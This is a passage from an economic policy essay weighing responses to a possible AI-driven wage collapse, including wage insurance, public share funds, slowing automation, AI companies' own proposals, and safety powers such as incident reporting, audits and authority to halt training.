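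Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost estimate might not hold if the program covered a much larger share of displaced workers. A person who takes a job sooner may be taking it from somebody else, and this matters more when millions are looking. After a general collapse in wages, the estimate would not hold at all. If everybody's pay halved and everybody qualified, covering half of the loss would cost a quarter of the country's former wage bill, just when revenue from taxes on pay had collapsed. Many people would not qualify, because they would have kept their work for less pay, as the weavers did and as a translator paid by the word would.

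Wage insurance is suited to the period while wages are still rising, when AI hurts some occupations but others are still hiring. It would suit call center staff in 2026, for example. It might also reduce political unrest, since threshing machines were less closely linked to riots in places where farm laborers could leave for other jobs.

### Owning part of the machines

Workers who owned capital would gain from the change that cut their pay. Korinek and Suh's example can show how much they would need to own. At the wage peak, a worker earns 6.8 and capital earns 1.3 per worker. When wages have fallen back to 1, capital earns 10 per worker. The table gives a worker's income at different fractions of an equal share of the country's capital.

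| Fraction of an equal share owned | Income at the wage peak | Income after the collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 1.0 | −85% |
| A quarter | 7.1 | 3.5 | −51% |
| Half | 7.5 | 6.0 | −20% |
| Two thirds | 7.7 | 7.7 | almost none |

The steep example exaggerates both the fall in wages and the rise in profits, but the pattern holds in milder cases too. Small holdings protect people poorly, but large ones could replace most of a lost wage.

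Alaska has the best-known fund that pays every resident. A 1976 constitutional amendment sends at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend, in recent years usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a person. The constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but only ordinary law protects the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend while the principal stayed intact, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

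Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of the major AI companies, a stake worth $7 trillion according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), or about $20,000 per American. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4% a year would give each person roughly $800 annually. The payment would approach a wage only if the companies became many times more valuable, which is the situation the fund is meant for.

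Support for such a fund already exists. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% of people surveyed would make AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund. In June, President Trump spoke of making the public a partner in AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Shared ownership may therefore be an exception to the rule that people don't want protection during a boom, perhaps because they see a dividend as a share of the gains.

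Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. A state owns the oil under its land, and the oil cannot move, whereas an AI company can build its next data center abroad. A fund of AI shares would also lose money whenever regulators delayed a release. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, fears that such a fund would tie social programs to the industry's success. This is a serious problem because the people who most need strict safety rules would have a reason to vote against them.

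A fund that bought shares in the whole stock market would reduce the conflict. It would still own the listed AI companies in proportion to their size, and would gain if AI raised profits elsewhere. The government could put the shares in individual accounts, which would be harder to raid than a yearly dividend. Anthropic wants to extend the capital accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in exposed jobs. It argues that this must start before disruption is visible, because the accounts need years to grow. At a 7% annual return, $5,000 would grow to about $9,800 if deposited ten years before a collapse, but only about $5,700 if deposited two years before. Anthropic also wants the accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies, which would bring back part of the conflict.

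### Slowing automation down

A government could also try to keep wages rising by limiting how fast machines take over tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate this policy in a scenario where machines can do everything after 20 years. The government leaves automation alone for the first 14 years, because faster automation is still good for wages. After that, it limits automation to the pace at which wages grow fastest, which is about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year with their parameter values. Wages then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing.

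Slowing automation loses little output at first, but the loss eventually approaches 100% of what full automation could have produced. Output would still grow, so people would not get poorer, but they would be far poorer than they could have been. If full automation made the economy twenty times as large as the slowed one, a 10% tax on the larger economy would raise twice the entire output of the smaller. Once the gap is that wide, slowing down makes sense only if the government cannot collect such a tax or would not share the revenue. In the first years, when little output is lost, slowing down could give the government time to set up the tax.

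Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. At around 10% unemployment, it would support rules and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. It says these must apply to all firms, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. Countries face the same problem, and nobody has proposed a convincing way to make them all slow down. A milder version gives tax credits to companies that retrain and keep their staff, but these credits can keep unproductive firms in business.

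More investment in the physical economy might keep wages up without reducing output. In *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, Kording and Marinescu show that after intelligence work is fully automated, both AI and physical capital still raise wages, but the gain from extra AI levels off as long as intelligence work and physical work complement each other. Once diagnoses cost almost nothing, another data center does little for a nurse's pay, but another clinic with beds and equipment lets more nurses do useful work. Clinics, power lines and housing take years to plan and build, so it makes sense to start while wages are still rising. This approach fails if the new physical capital is mostly robots that can replace the nurse.

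### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

Both companies have published proposals that would cost them money. The ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) include a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital gains and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. OpenAI describes them as a starting point for discussion and offers research grants of up to $100,000. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* sets out plans to support easier access to unemployment insurance and wider wage insurance.

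Anthropic's proposals are most detailed for mild disruption. They include wage insurance, training grants linked to particular employers, and money for states that make it easier to enter licensed occupations. About 24% of American workers hold some certificate or license to practice their occupation, and professionals whose pay was falling would probably want entry made harder. For unemployment above historical peaks, the case closest to a late collapse, Anthropic lists possible taxes and payments but says it is not ready to advocate any of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone a little further in a personal essay. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), he suggested that a tax on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if the demand for labor fell permanently.

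Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds $350 million of the company's own money for research and a fellowship program. In October 2026 Anthropic also proposed putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) gives the company's valuation as nearly $1 trillion, which would make the shares worth almost $50 billion. That is about $150 per American if divided equally, though the money may go to nonprofits or particular groups of people instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the board could add 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base. If these rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would bring the stake to 15%. This resembles an automatic trigger, except that the board decides whether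 to add the shares. Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

Critics question the companies' motives. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that they want to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and poor profits. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI now recommends audits and incident reports like those in California's SB 1047, the bill it lobbied Governor Newsom to veto. By contrast, Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's ideas as more comprehensive than anything policymakers have produced.

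Hall's criticism would apply even if the companies meant well. Hall argues that lasting settlements come from bargaining between groups that both have power, and that the public has not yet organized or decided what it wants. If the companies make an offer now, displaced workers may accept it and then ask for more. Hall would rather have the companies supply data on how people use AI, so that workers can bargain well later. But if wages collapse late, workers would be bargaining after losing most of their power, whereas they would already own any shares transferred during the boom.

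### Safety powers that could outlast unrest

Safety rules and income support need separate agencies. If wages collapsed, an agency responsible for both would face pressure to treat every layoff as an emergency and to move its inspectors to whatever voters were angriest about.

Incident reporting would probably survive unrest best. It costs little, and a missed deadline is easy to prove, so officials need no courage to enforce it. But a company can leave an incident out, so the same power should include protection for whistleblowers. Audits need trained people and access to the systems. They would be more likely to last if developers paid for them through a fixed fee, because a government short of tax revenue would then save nothing by cancelling them. The state laws that take effect by 2028 will provide the first experience of both reporting and audits.

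The authority to halt training is the most valuable of the three powers in an emergency. It is also the easiest to lose, because officials would rarely use it, each use would cost a company a great deal, and by then the company might be paying much of the government's revenue. Anthropic's framework for advanced AI includes government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, but blocking deployment would not necessarily stop a company from training the system or using it internally. During unrest, a president could also abuse a power over training to punish a company for its politics. A law passed in calm times could reduce the risks of both losing the power and abusing it by listing the test results that justify a halt and ending each halt after, say, 30 days unless a court extends it. No country has tried this, so how well it would work is conjecture.

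Early rules also need defenders. Britain's factory inspectors kept working through the strikes of 1842, when the campaigners who had demanded inspection were still pressing for shorter hours. AI inspectors have no such movement behind them, but auditors who earn fees, security agencies worried about cyberattacks and parents' groups would each defend part of the system. Some companies might too, since a developer that already pays for audits does not want a careless rival to escape them. Anthropic funds a group that supports transparency rules and opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts something stronger. A company's support can change with its interests, so the rules would be safer with defenders who don't sell AI.

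### If the collapse never comes

Hall thinks it would be a mistake to enact radical measures now. Economists do not forecast a jobs collapse as the most likely outcome, and experts have been confidently wrong before, as in the 1960s, when they expected a "population bomb" to become the most important issue of their time. A government that slowed automation today could lose years of growth to prevent a collapse that would not have happened anyway.

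Waiting is risky too. Hall expects politicians in a crisis to use whatever ideas are available, and wants good ones drafted and tested years ahead. A low-regret choice is one that would be worthwhile even if wages never fell, and that a government could not put in place quickly if they did.

Any recession would justify repairing unemployment insurance, and any larger program of cash payments could use the same systems. Many states still run it on old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic, took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, argues for support flexible enough to suit either a brief rise in unemployment or a lasting shortage of jobs. Generous benefits generally do little to discourage work, and any such effect matters less if jobs are scarce.

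Publishing pay per working-age adult every quarter would cost almost nothing. A randomized American trial of wage insurance would show whether the results found at age 50 also hold for a 30-year-old programmer. Incident reports and audits are worth having to deal with accidents and misuse, whatever happens to pay. A broad share fund would need a lot of money, but the public would keep the shares even if the forecast is wrong.

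A compulsory transfer of half of the AI companies' stock is riskier, since it could drive investment away while wages were still rising. Limits on the pace of automation are the worst choice to adopt now, because they reduce output in the years when automation is most likely to be raising pay. A legislature could still draft the limits now and decide how far pay per adult would have to fall before it debated them.
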